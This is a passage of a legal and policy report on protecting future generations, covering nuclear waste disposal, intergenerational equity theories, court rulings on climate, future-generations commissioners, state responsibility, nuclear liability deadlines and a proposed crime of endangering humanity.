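The clay caused much of the last delay. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, a statement from December 2025, explained that Posiva had replaced the clay it originally planned to use and still had to show how the new material would behave. For STUK, long-term safety means safety for at least tens of thousands of years. The ministry had wanted the regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 but had to extend the deadline repeatedly, because the government could grant the licence only if the opinion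 was favourable.

Politics also helped Finland build its repository. In 1994 the Finnish parliament banned the export of spent fuel, so reactor owners had to deal with it in Finland. The municipality of Eurajoki approved the choice of site, and parliament ratified the decision in principle in 2001, according to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain and later overrode Nevada's formal objection. The country still has no repository for spent fuel, although the American standard covers a million years.

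### Why waste was easier than other dangers

Both countries had advantages that lawmakers lack for most other technologies. They knew the hazard and the operator, the site was fixed, and they collected money while the reactors were earning it. American utilities paid into a Nuclear Waste Fund based on how much electricity they generated. According to a Finnish Government statement, the owner of the Loviisa reactors also pays into a national fund.

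| Danger | Hazard well understood | Identified operator | Fixed site | Money set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent nuclear fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Greenhouse gases | Largely | No, there are billions of sources | No | Rarely |
| Engineered pathogen | Only partly | Yes, until others copy the work | Only until release | Rarely |
| Nuclear arsenal | Yes, but not the chance of use | Yes | Partly | Not for a war's victims |

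The most important advantage is that radioactive decay does not depend on anybody's decisions. The Academy thought it could foresee the geology of Yucca Mountain for a million years, but human behaviour for a few hundred at most. The EPA therefore assumed that future residents near the site would live much as people there do now. That assumption is reasonable for estimating how much groundwater somebody might drink, but it would be useless for estimating the danger from an engineered pathogen, which depends on who will have the knowledge and what they will want to do with it.

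Engineers can study the rock at a fixed site for decades, and people nearby have a reason to insist that they do it properly. A pathogen has no permanent neighbours to apply that pressure. If a laboratory publishes its method, there may also soon be no single operator to license or charge.

A fund is also easier to create when an industry sells electricity every day and engineers can estimate the cost of its waste. Nobody can calculate a sensible fee for a laboratory that will probably do no harm but might cause a pandemic. Money alone is also not enough, as the American fund accumulated tens of billions of dollars without producing a repository. In 2013 a court told the government to stop charging the utilities while it had no plan for the waste.

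Deep burial also depends much less on later governments than its million-year horizon suggests. Finns have to follow the rules until the 2120s and seal the tunnels properly. After that, the copper, clay and rock should contain the fuel even if nobody remembers it is there. By contrast, a nuclear arsenal or a laboratory that keeps dangerous pathogens is safe only if people manage it well for as long as it exists.

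## Whether people not yet born can have rights, standing or representatives

Finland is burying its spent nuclear fuel partly to protect people not yet born, who cannot vote, complain or sue. Pedersen and Sulyok (2024), in *Future generations litigation and transformative changes in environmental governance*, point out that the law has recognized for decades that future people deserve consideration, but this recognition is often weak. The Paris Agreement, for example, mentions fairness between generations only in its preamble, which creates no obligation by itself.

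Future generations are people who do not yet exist but will. The term leaves out children alive today, although children bring many of the lawsuits about the future. A legal system can protect future people in five ways, and it can adopt one without the others:

- It can impose a *duty concerning* them. The parties to the Joint Convention owe one another an effort to spare later generations from radiation, but they do not owe it to those generations.
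- It can make future people the ones to whom a government *owes* the duty, so that a breach wrongs them.
- It can give them *rights*, meaning claims of their own that a government must respect even when living voters would prefer otherwise.
- It can give *standing* to somebody who brings a claim for them in court.
- It can let somebody *represent* them politically while a decision is still open.

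Laws against cruelty to animals show that a duty can exist without a corresponding right. In most countries a dog has no rights, but an owner who beats it commits an offence. Infants have rights that an adult has to assert for them.

### The planetary trust

Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, developed the leading theory of fairness between generations, which lawyers call intergenerational equity, in the 1980s. In private law, a trustee looks after property for a beneficiary and may not use it up. Brown Weiss treats each generation as both trustee and beneficiary. It holds the Earth in trust for later generations and may use it as a beneficiary of earlier ones, but must pass it on in no worse condition, on balance, than it received it. A group of UN legal experts took up the idea in 1995 and said that the quality of the environment, the options it offers and access to it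 should stay comparable across generations.

Brown Weiss, in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* (1997), argues that a future generation holds rights as a class, and that its members acquire individual rights once they are alive. Paul Barresi had wanted to rely on individual rights and agreements among living people, because Western countries accept these more readily. She replies that the theory must also suit African and Asian traditions, since developing countries would probably become major contributors to long-term environmental damage. She also concedes that the theory could drop rights and speak only of duties, as the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin did with duties towards humankind at large.

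The trust theory suits things that a generation inherits and can leave intact, such as a forest or a stable climate. It gives less guidance about new technology. If one generation leaves the next a cure for most cancers and a simple recipe for a pandemic, its successors are healthier but in more danger, and the phrase "on balance" does not specify how to weigh the benefit against the danger. There is also no court to supervise a generation as there is for a private trustee.

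### The Maastricht Principles

The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) make the boldest claim that future people have rights. A group chaired by Sandy Liebenberg drafted the principles, and experts adopted them after nearly six years of work. The signatories include current and former members of international human rights bodies, but no government adopted the principles, so they are not legally binding.

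The drafters start from the fact that human rights treaties speak of "all members of the human family" and set no limit in time. They conclude that future generations are already entitled to every human right. Several of their principles bear directly on catastrophic technology:

- A government discriminates against future people if it discounts the effects of present conduct on their lives and rights.
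- Whoever wants to carry out a risky activity bears the burden of proof in all circumstances.
- A state violates future people's rights by developing nuclear or biological weapons, or AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of those rights.
- A state also violates them by failing to regulate research, including genetic engineering, that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk.

These rules would change the law a great deal. The principle on discounting would rule out the usual method of valuing distant deaths in American regulation, and the rule on proof goes further than the ICJ was willing to go in *Pulp Mills*. The drafters say their text partly states existing law and partly develops it, which leaves judges to decide which parts are already law.

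The argument from silence is also weak. Governments that set no time limit in a treaty of 1950 or 1966 were probably not thinking about people in the year 3000. But courts have stretched old treaties to cover situations the drafters never imagined. They could do so again, and could cite the Maastricht Principles in support.

### Whether someone who does not exist can have a right

A simple objection is that people who do not exist cannot have anything, including rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives the usual answer: an act can violate a right that does not exist until later. If a company buries leaking drums today and they poison a child in 2126, the child will have a right to health then, and the company will have violated it by burying the drums.

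Philosophers also disagree about what a right is for. On the *will theory*, a right is the power to enforce or waive someone else's duty. People born in 2126 can never exercise that power over people who died in 2090, so on this theory they have no rights against those earlier people. On the *interest theory*, a right protects something that matters to its holder, whether or not the holder can enforce it. The interest theory fits human rights law better, because the law already gives rights to newborn babies, who cannot enforce them either.

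### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a harder problem. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. The European Commission estimated that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, a programme that sends students to universities abroad. A national choice about energy or defence would have similar effects, and after a century or two almost nobody alive would have been born under the alternative policy.

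Suppose a government chooses a cheap nuclear programme over an expensive one, and in 300 years its waste makes a woman called Anna ill. If the government had chosen the expensive programme, different people would have met, and Anna would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, the choice has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Compensation law normally requires that comparison, so Anna seems to have no claim.

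English judges faced a version of the problem in *McKay v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1982). A girl born with severe disabilities claimed that doctors should have given her mother the chance to end the pregnancy. The judges rejected the claim, partly because they thought a court could not compare a disabled life with no life at all.

One reply changes the definition of harm. On the *threshold* view, a government harms Anna if it leaves her below a minimum to which everyone is entitled, such as safe drinking water, whatever would have happened otherwise. Human rights law often works this way. A prisoner in a filthy cell does not have to prove that he would have lived better outside. But the threshold view misses some obvious harms, such as the theft of a millionaire's car, which leaves the owner far above any minimum. Some philosophers therefore count an act as harmful if it leaves someone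 either below the minimum or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Another reply comes from debates about reparations for slavery and expulsion. The victims' descendants might not exist without the original wrong, but each generation is also harmed by the later failure to compensate its parents. The same reasoning applies to Anna: once she is alive, every year in which her government fails to repair the store leaves her worse off than she would have been if it had. This argument works because a state outlives its governments, but it fails if repair has become impossible or the state no longer exists.

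The duty of prevention avoids most of the difficulty because it protects the neighbouring state, which is the same legal person whoever lives there. Parfit's problem is therefore serious for a future individual seeking damages, but much less so for a rule about what a government must do now.

### The missing victims of extinction

If an engineered virus killed everyone in 2150, most of the victims would be people who have not been born yet, and they would have the same right to life as anybody else. If the virus killed ten billion people and prevented a trillion later births, only the ten billion would be victims under a theory based on rights, because nobody has a right to be brought into existence.

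According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an account based on rights may give no reason to prefer a flourishing future to one with no people. A virus that painlessly made everyone sterile, for example, would violate the reproductive rights of living people, but after they had died of old age, nobody would be left to complain.

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations define future generations as those who "will exist", which excludes anyone whom extinction would prevent from existing. They also deny that anyone has a right to be born, with good reason, since such a right could oblige women to have children. As a result, the Principles protect the people who will live in the future but do not protect humanity's continued existence.

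Some philosophers base the duty to protect future people on what we owe to the living and the dead instead of on rights held by the unborn. They argue that scientists, builders and parents work on projects that make sense only if others continue them, so anyone who made that impossible would wrong them, including those who have died. Lawmakers can also impose a duty without giving anyone a right to enforce it for their own sake. The ban on biological weapons, for example, applies whether or not anyone can identify the people it benefits.

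| Legal theory | Works although present choices change who is born? | Counts people whom extinction would prevent? |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of future individuals, with harm measured by comparison | No | No |
| Rights of future individuals to a minimum standard | Yes | No |
| Rights of a future generation as a class | Yes | Doubtful, since the class would be empty |
| Rights of living people | Yes | No |
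| Duties without right-holders | Yes | Yes, if the duty covers human survival |

A court would rarely need the last column, because the death of every living person is reason enough to stop an experiment if the danger is real. The generations that would never be born matter more when a government decides how much to spend on reducing a very small chance of extinction, because counting them can multiply the loss by a hundred or more.

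### Due regard at the International Court of Justice

The idea that judges should speak for the unborn predates the climate cases. In 1995 New Zealand tried to reopen a case against French nuclear tests, and the ICJ declined to hear it. Judge Weeramantry dissented, comparing the court to a trustee for an infant who cannot speak and saying that the rights of New Zealand's people include those of "unborn posterity". His reasoning suggests that a state can sue to protect its future citizens without any change in the rules on standing, but its government must be willing to bring the claim and the opposing state must have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

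In 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice two questions about climate change, both of which mentioned future generations. The court addressed intergenerational equity in paragraphs 155 to 157 of its 2025 advisory opinion. It described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. But it treated intergenerational equity only as a guide to interpreting existing rules, which it cannot displace or exceed. States must have "due regard" for the interests of future generations when they plan, adopt and carry out policies under their existing obligations.

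Due regard may be a real procedural duty. Foster, in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, thinks it could require a government to analyse the interests at stake, which would let a national court ask whether a ministry had done so. Lawrence worries that officials could instead write that they have considered future generations and then carry on as before. Lalonde thinks due regard requires very little, and adds that judges still tend to wait until at least some of the harm has happened.

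Vice-President Sebutinde went further in a separate opinion, writing that states owe their obligations to protect the climate to future generations as well as present ones. According to Foster, she took account of the Maastricht Principles and of a declaration on future generations that governments adopted in 2024. Lawrence agrees with her conclusion but notes that she did not spell out its legal basis. Foster suggests that the basis could be the old maxim that nobody may use their property to injure others, which the ICJ recognized in *Corfu Channel*. The maxim could cover people in the future as well as people across a border, so a state might breach the law by causing future people "manifestly excessive" harm. The court's opinion does not rule this out.

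The judges also observed that individuals usually have no standing to sue states over the climate unless a treaty grants it. In May 2026 the General Assembly backed the opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those that voted against it.

### Regional human rights courts

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights published its climate opinion in July 2025, the same month as the ICJ. It found an "emerging trend" towards recognizing future generations as holders of rights, and it cited the Maastricht Principles. Lawrence stresses a more practical passage, in which the judges said that climate plans must not place disproportionate burdens on future generations. From this they derived a duty to take immediate and intermediate steps towards carbon neutrality, so a government cannot promise to reach it in 2050 and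 leave all the work until then. They applied the same standard to burdens on people alive today. They did not settle whether anyone could bring a case on behalf of future generations.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Switzerland's climate policy. The court said that the European Convention protects people who are currently alive. But it relaxed the rules on who may sue, partly because it recognized that future generations will suffer more from climate change and have no part in present decisions. The association won, while the four women's own complaints failed because the court did not consider them affected enough as individuals.

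The Pan African Lawyers Union and the African Climate Platform asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights for an opinion in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *African Court Should Protect People Displaced by Climate Change* (2026). The court has not yet issued it. In mid-November 2026, allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reported that the opinion was due in 2027 and that about 117 organisations and states had filed submissions. The petition lists future generations as a vulnerable group, so the judges have a direct reason to discuss them.

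### What national courts did for the unborn

The Philippine case *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993) is the usual example of standing for future generations. Forty-two children sued to stop the leasing of rainforest to loggers. The Supreme Court allowed them to sue for themselves and for generations yet unborn, relying on "intergenerational responsibility" and a constitutional right to a healthy environment. It sent the case back for trial without cancelling any leases. Brown Weiss reports that an executive order later cancelled 65 of them.

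The children had standing in their own right, so the statement about unborn generations may not have changed the result. Justice Marvic Leonen of the same court pointed out a danger in it in 2014. A judgment normally binds the people the claimant sued on behalf of. If a poorly prepared claimant sues in the name of future Filipinos and loses, a court might later tell those Filipinos that it has already decided the matter.

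In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court protected young people's future freedom without giving the unborn any rights. Germany's climate law set targets only up to 2030. On the estimate the judges used, the country could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, and the law would let it emit nearly all of that by 2030. The young claimants would then face drastic restrictions on travel, heating and work in the 2030s. The court held that this already threatened their freedom and ordered parliament to plan for the years after 2030. Parliament responded within months by moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

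Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. The country's Constitutional Court treated this as a duty that gives no one a corresponding right, and said that people not yet born have no fundamental rights. Colombia's Supreme Court, by contrast, wrote in 2018 that the protection of fundamental rights extends to people not yet born, and ordered the government to draw up an "intergenerational pact" to end deforestation in the Amazon.

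The claimants in *Neubauer* succeeded because the burden would fall on them within their lifetimes. Nobody now alive could make the same argument about a canister that will leak in 500 years. With a dangerous virus experiment, the difficulty is proving the danger, and a claimant needs no theory about people not yet born because the experiment threatens living people immediately.

### What law professors think

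Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed just over 500 legal academics in English-speaking countries for *Protecting Future Generations* (2021). On average, they wanted the law to give people living a century or more from now over three times as much protection as they thought it gave. About 72% considered legal mechanisms among the most predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future, and they thought environmental and constitutional law were especially promising. They also thought there was a plausible legal basis for giving future generations standing in at least some cases. These views varied little with age, gender or politics.

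The survey measures what professors would like the law to provide, and it cannot show that the law already does so. Academics who care about the future were probably more willing to respond. The answers also come from a legal tradition that trusts courts to develop the law, and professors in China or France might have answered differently. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss standing for future people as a fringe idea among lawyers.

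### The case against appealing to future generations

Humphreys thinks that talk of future generations distracts governments from people alive today. He argues that climate debate relies on ideas of sacrifice and legacy and on imagined scenarios of the future, and that this blurs important boundaries. The phrase "present generation", for example, groups an oil executive in Texas with a farmer in Chad, although the executive has caused far more of the damage.

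Two replies appeared in the same journal in 2023. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla argued that Humphreys had overlooked non-Western traditions in which duties to ancestors and descendants are part of present struggles for justice. Wewerinke-Singh had helped draft the Maastricht Principles, under which states should remedy injustice among the living, partly to avoid passing it on. Peter Lawrence replied that future people will really suffer from today's emissions, and that international law must consider them as well as the present poor. Humphreys stood by his criticism in a rejoinder, *Taking Future Generations Seriously*.

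On climate change, the evidence since then mostly favours the replies. In the African proceedings, lawyers seeking protection for future generations are also seeking reparations for present drought and flooding. The Inter-American Court applied the same standard to burdens on present and future generations. But Humphreys identified a real temptation for governments, since promising due regard for the year 2200 costs nothing, while money for a flooded village has to come out of this year's budget.

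### Representatives and the powers they had

Political representation has an advantage over a lawsuit because a representative can object before a decision is made. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, a later restatement of Brown Weiss's theory, includes representation among six strategies for protecting the future. Governments moved slightly in this direction at the UN in September 2024, when they adopted the non-binding Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it, they took note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations, which does not create the post, fund it or oblige anyone to consult the envoy. They also agreed to review progress at a meeting during the General Assembly's 2028–29 session.

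National experience gives a better idea of what such a post might achieve.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a former judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from public bodies, give opinions on bills, and ask for reasonable time to prepare those opinions, which in practice allowed him to delay legislation. Some members complained about the cost and the interference. The Knesset appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and it repealed the law establishing the commission in 2010.

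Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop, seek the suspension of official permits and take part in court cases. In 2012 a constitutional reform turned the office into a deputy's post under a general human rights ombudsman, with much less power to act alone.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews their work and publishes recommendations. A public body must follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same aim, and it must publish its response. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh government abandoned the plan. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her objection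 mattered. Courts have given little support to the law that created the post. When campaigners tried to use its central duty to stop a school closure, a High Court judge called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

| Office | Strongest power | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Could hold up bills while preparing an opinion | No successor after 2006, repealed in 2010 |
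| Hungary | Could seek to suspend permits and join court cases | Became a deputy's post in 2012 |
| Wales | Public bodies must answer its recommendations publicly | Has operated since 2016 |

The two offices that could obstruct the government lost their powers, while the one that mainly requires officials to explain themselves survived. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and Hungary's government may not have been targeting its ombudsman for future generations, since it merged several specialist ombudsmen at the same time. But the pattern is what one would expect when legislators can abolish a critic by an ordinary vote. A representative's powers to delay government action are therefore much more useful if the constitution protects the office.

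Access to information mattered in all three countries, because an official who learns of a plan after its adoption is too late to change it. The right to a public answer is also valuable and puts little burden on a government. An international office would need both, and could also benefit from the power to request advisory opinions from the ICJ. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly may authorize other UN organs to make such requests. If it created a commission for future generations and gave it that authority, the commission could put legal questions about a dangerous technology to the court without first winning a vote in the Assembly each time.

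No office that represents future people can know exactly what they will want. They will presumably want clean water and protection from plague, but a representative asked about nuclear power would have to weigh less carbon in the air against more waste in the ground. Future people also cannot remove a representative who misrepresents them, as living voters can.

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose to reduce that problem by choosing representatives at random. Their "futures assembly" would have 50 to 250 citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and give non-binding advice. They point to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly led to the referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion. The Irish case is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can settle a bitter dispute, but weaker evidence that they will defend people in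 the distant future, because the Irish members were deciding about their own society and many had a personal interest in the answer.

Another proposal is a "posterity impact statement", which would extend environmental assessment to the long-term effects of new laws. States would find this easier to accept, because many already require assessments of large projects. A written statement would also give judges something to check when a government claims to have had due regard for future generations.

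## Responsibility and remedies when harm comes late

A representative of future generations can object to a dangerous project while officials are still deciding on it. If officials approve the project and it harms another state, the injured state has to rely on the law of state responsibility, the general rules on what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. The International Law Commission set out these rules in 59 articles in 2001. States have not turned the articles into a treaty, but the International Court of Justice regards many of them as customary international law.

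A claimant state must show that the conduct was the other state's own (attribution) and that it broke an obligation binding on that state at the time (breach). To obtain compensation, the claimant must also show that it suffered damage (injury) and that the breach caused the damage (causation). It can demand that the other state stop the wrongful conduct (cessation) and make up for the damage (reparation).

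Suppose that in 2030 a government licenses a private waste storage site near its border without having anyone test the containers. In 2080 the containers leak into the neighbouring country's groundwater.

### Attribution and the date of the breach

The fifty-year delay makes little difference to attribution, because a state remains responsible for what its ministries did under earlier governments. Nor does it matter much that a private company ran the store, because such a claim concerns the state's own failure to regulate, as the ICJ explained in its 2025 climate opinion. The neighbour therefore needs the ministry's licensing file, which may be lost by 2080. If the state has broken up, the neighbour must also establish which successor, if any, has inherited the responsibility.

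The date of the breach is harder to settle. Under Article 14(3) of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state required to prevent a particular event breaches its obligation "when the event occurs". In 1978 Roberto Ago, then drafting the rules for the International Law Commission, had proposed a blunter version, under which there is no breach unless the event happens. On this approach, the government with the untested containers goes fifty years without breaching any duty to prevent pollution. The ICJ relied on Article 14(3) in its 2007 ruling on the duty to prevent genocide.

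In 2025, however, the ICJ said that a state commits a wrongful act if it fails to exercise due diligence, and that it is responsible whether or not the act causes harm. On that reading, the breach occurred in 2030, when the ministry issued the licence. This is hard to reconcile with the position of the International Law Commission, which treats most duties of prevention as duties of best effort and still applies Article 14(3) to them. The court did not have to choose between the two positions, because climate change had already caused significant harm, and it left the timing of any breach to individual cases.

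Either date can help the claimant. If the breach occurs in 2030, the neighbour can complain before anything leaks, and its claim survives even if the treaty that imposed the duty ends in 2060. If the breach occurs only in 2080, the neighbour cannot rely on that treaty, but a stricter one adopted in 2070 may apply.

Preparing to do something unlawful is usually not a breach in itself. In the dispute over dams on the Danube, Czechoslovakia spent almost a year building works to divert the river, but the ICJ held that it broke the law only when it diverted the water. Until then it could still have abandoned the plan. By the same reasoning, a state could build a laboratory for a forbidden experiment without being in breach, unless the rule against the experiment also covers preparation.

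A breach doesn't continue just because the damage does. The International Law Commission gives the example of torture, whose victims may suffer long after it ends. Where a state has to prevent pollution, as in the *Trail Smelter* case, the breach continues for as long as the pollution does. But if a state had to keep certain information from being published, such as a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, there may be nothing left to stop after publication, because the purpose of the obligation has already been defeated.

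Under Article 15, a series of acts can together form one breach, which dates from the first act in the series (or the first after the obligation came into force). The article covers only obligations that define the wrong by the whole series, such as the bans on genocide and apartheid. No general rule makes it unlawful to run a small risk of nuclear war year after year, so states would have to create one before Article 15 could apply to a danger that builds up over decades.

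### Who can sue before anyone is hurt

The neighbour can claim compensation as an injured state in 2080, but in 2030 it has suffered no damage, and a country on another continent may never suffer any. A state that has suffered no damage can still have a claim if the obligation is *erga omnes*, meaning that a state owes it to the international community as a whole.

The ICJ held in 2025 that obligations to protect the climate from greenhouse gases are owed to all states, because all states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state may therefore invoke another state's breach of its customary duties, and any party to the climate treaties may invoke another party's breach of those treaties. An uninjured state cannot claim compensation for itself, but it can demand that the wrongful conduct stop, ask for guarantees against repetition,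 and claim reparation for the injured state or the other beneficiaries of the obligation.

The same reasoning might apply to an engineered pathogen, since every state has an interest in avoiding a pandemic, but the judges were dealing only with greenhouse gases. The argument is much weaker for groundwater shared by two countries. *Erga omnes* status also does not give the court jurisdiction, which still depends on the consent of the state being sued. In 2022 the ICJ allowed The Gambia, which was not itself injured, to sue Myanmar, but both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, which provides for such cases.

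A case at the International Court of Justice usually takes years. A claimant can ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders to protect the parties' rights until judgment. Because such an order restrains a state before the court has found it at fault, the judges require urgency, meaning a real and imminent risk that irreparable harm will occur before they decide the case. If the harm would come later, the judgment itself may still prevent it.

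In 2006 Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to halt construction of pulp mills on the river it shares with Uruguay. The court refused, partly because the mills would not start operating for at least another year, so any threat of pollution was not imminent. But in 1973 it had told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand, although any resulting cancers might have taken decades to appear. The fallout itself was imminent, and nobody could remove it afterwards. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and carried on testing. The two orders suggest that a claimant worried about distant harm should concentrate on the last step that can still be undone, which for a waste store may be the sealing of the shaft.

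### Causation and many contributors

Causation matters mainly for reparation. The claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its damage. Some governments told the ICJ in 2025 that nobody could prove such a link for climate change, and others said that judges should presume it. The court rejected both positions and separated two questions. The first is whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, which scientists can often answer. The second is how much of the damage a particular state's breach caused, which depends on the facts of each case.

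Delay makes the second part harder. By 2080 an earthquake may have cracked the containers, or a factory may have polluted the same groundwater. Another cause does not excuse the government, but the neighbour still has to show what the failure to test contributed.

If several states are at fault, the injured state may sue any one of them without suing the rest, and judges can divide responsibility for the damage. The ICJ thought this workable for climate change because scientists can calculate each country's past and present emissions. With dangerous research, there is no comparable record to show how much each country contributed if, for example, laboratories in five countries each publish part of a method, someone combines the parts, and a pandemic results.

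The court left the most difficult questions to later cases, including when a breach began, how to divide responsibility among states, and how much anyone should pay.

### Stopping the breach and repairing the damage

Cessation is most useful before the harm occurs, and it does not require proof of damage. A court could order the government to withdraw the licence or test the containers in 2030, or to contain the leak in 2080 if that is still possible. A breach does not cancel the original obligation, so a government that issued a bad licence must still take proper care of the store.

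Reparation should, as far as possible, restore the situation that would have existed without the breach. The ICJ accepted that this is often impossible with environmental harm, in which case the responsible state owes compensation. If the amount of damage is uncertain, judges may, in exceptional cases, award a single overall sum based on the range of possibilities in the evidence. They may also declare that the state acted unlawfully, which could matter to survivors but would not repair the damage.

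General international law sets no fixed deadline for a claim. In 1989 the Pacific state of Nauru sued Australia over phosphate mining that took place before Nauru's independence in 1968. Australia argued that the claim was too late. The ICJ allowed it to proceed but warned that a long delay can make a claim inadmissible. The neighbour in the example would be safer if it protested as soon as it learned about the containers.

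### Deadlines in the nuclear liability treaties

Governments have also created a way for victims of nuclear accidents to seek compensation without bringing a claim against a state. Under the *1963 Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, usually called the Vienna Convention, victims can claim from the operator of the installation without proving that it was careless. In return, they must normally sue within ten years of the accident. For material that was stolen, lost, dumped or abandoned, the period also ends no later than twenty years after that event. An abandoned drum that first leaks after 25 years could therefore injure people whose right to compensation has already expired.

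Many countries normally allow thirty years for claims. The negotiators knew that radiation can cause illness long after an accident, and the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, accepts in its explanatory texts that too short a period would be unfair. But it justifies the ten-year limit by the difficulty of proving what caused a late illness and by the burden on operators and insurers of keeping money available for claims that might never come. A longer period might also delay payments to people whose injuries are already clear. The difficulty of proof is a poor reason for a deadline, because patients who cannot prove the cause would lose anyway. The deadline also excludes patients who could prove it, for instance because their cancer is so rare that radiation probably caused most cases.

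According to *Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions* (2006), a 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention extended the time limit for claims over death and personal injury to thirty years, but kept the ten-year limit for other claims. The longer period binds only states that joined the protocol.

Suppose a reactor accident in 2030 exposes a five-year-old girl to radiation, and doctors diagnose her with cancer in 2065. Under the original convention, her right to compensation would end in 2040, unless national law set a longer period because insurance or state funds covered the operator's liability for longer. Under the protocol, it would end in 2060, five years before her diagnosis. National law may also give victims at least three years to claim from the day they learn of the damage, but this cannot extend the overall deadline.

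Even without a deadline, she might lose on causation. If 40 out of every 100 people in her town would have developed cancer anyway, and the accident raised the number to 42, the chance that radiation caused any particular cancer is 2 in 42, or about 5%. A court that requires proof that the accident more likely than not caused the cancer would reject her claim and every other patient's, even though the accident would have caused 2,000 cancers in a town of 100,000.

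Her government might do better by suing the state that licensed the reactor. Her government could rely on statistics for the whole town and ask for an overall sum, and it would face no fixed deadline. But it would have to prove that the other state lacked diligence, and find a court with jurisdiction. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union, which had joined none of the nuclear liability treaties, denied any international legal obligation to other countries for the damage.

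### When nobody will be able to pay

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent an accident only if the company expects to pay for the damage. The damage can exceed everything the company owns long before it threatens the courts or human survival. A worse catastrophe may leave survivors but no working courts to hear their claims, and extinction would leave no claimant, defendant or court. The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage also exempts nuclear operators from liability for accidents directly due to armed conflict.

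Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $1 trillion. On average it causes $1 billion of harm a year, but it can never lose more than it owns.

| Arrangement | Most that the company or its insurer pays | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at $100 million | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Unlimited liability | $1 billion | $1 million |
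| Compulsory insurance for $10 billion | $10 billion | About $10 million |
| Yearly charge for the full risk | Not applicable, since it pays in advance | $1 billion |

If a company has unlimited liability, the threat of bankruptcy justifies spending only about $1 million a year on safety, a thousandth of the average harm. Delay weakens the incentive further. If the company discounts future costs at 7% a year, a payment due in 35 years counts for about 9% of its amount. The managers who took the risk will probably have retired by then.

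Compulsory insurance brings part of the cost forward because the company pays a premium now, and it gives the insurer a reason to inspect the plant. The Vienna Convention already requires a nuclear operator to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. If this falls short, the state must pay the difference, up to any limit it has set on the operator's liability. The convention permits a limit as low as $5 million in 1963 gold value, which experts at the IAEA put at about $93 million in June 2007. The agency also points out that insurance cannot be unlimited, and that unlimited liability could ruin an operator without adding much to what victims receive. Insurance can therefore cover accidents that the market can absorb, but not the largest losses.

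Another proposal is to make a company liable for creating a risk, even if no harm follows. The company would pay into a public fund each year, while it still exists and has money. The charge in the table might put the company out of business, which would be the right result if its benefits were worth less than $1 billion a year. But the charge depends on an estimate of the risk. The experts in the earlier virus example were split between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 billion, so for a trillion-dollar loss the charge could be $1 billion or $1,000. This makes the charge more practical for an industry with a long accident record than for a new technology. States would also need a new treaty or national laws to impose it, because reparation under general international law requires actual damage.

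### A crime of endangering humanity

Criminal law can threaten people with punishment in their own lifetimes. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) proposes a new international crime, postericide, defined as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". McKinnon considers humanity near extinction when a process is under way that would end the species if it continued.

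As with drunk driving, a prosecutor would not have to wait for a disaster or show that a particular act would have led to one. The conduct would only have to be of a kind that creates or worsens a process that could end in disaster. Usually only states and large companies would be capable of such conduct, but international criminal courts try individuals, so the defendants would be leaders and executives. McKinnon imagines a US president who withdraws from the Paris Agreement against scientific advice, after which China also leaves and the agreement survives but has no effect. In another of her cases, a company cools the planet with reflective particles and then goes bankrupt, causing temperatures to jump.

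McKinnon bases the crime of postericide on damage to human security, meaning people's reliable access to what they need to live. She does not base it on the loss of future generations, so she does not have to decide whether anyone wrongs people who will never be born. She also rejects an influential theory that victims of crimes against humanity must be attacked as members of a smaller group, such as an ethnic minority. That theory would exclude postericide because it endangers everybody.

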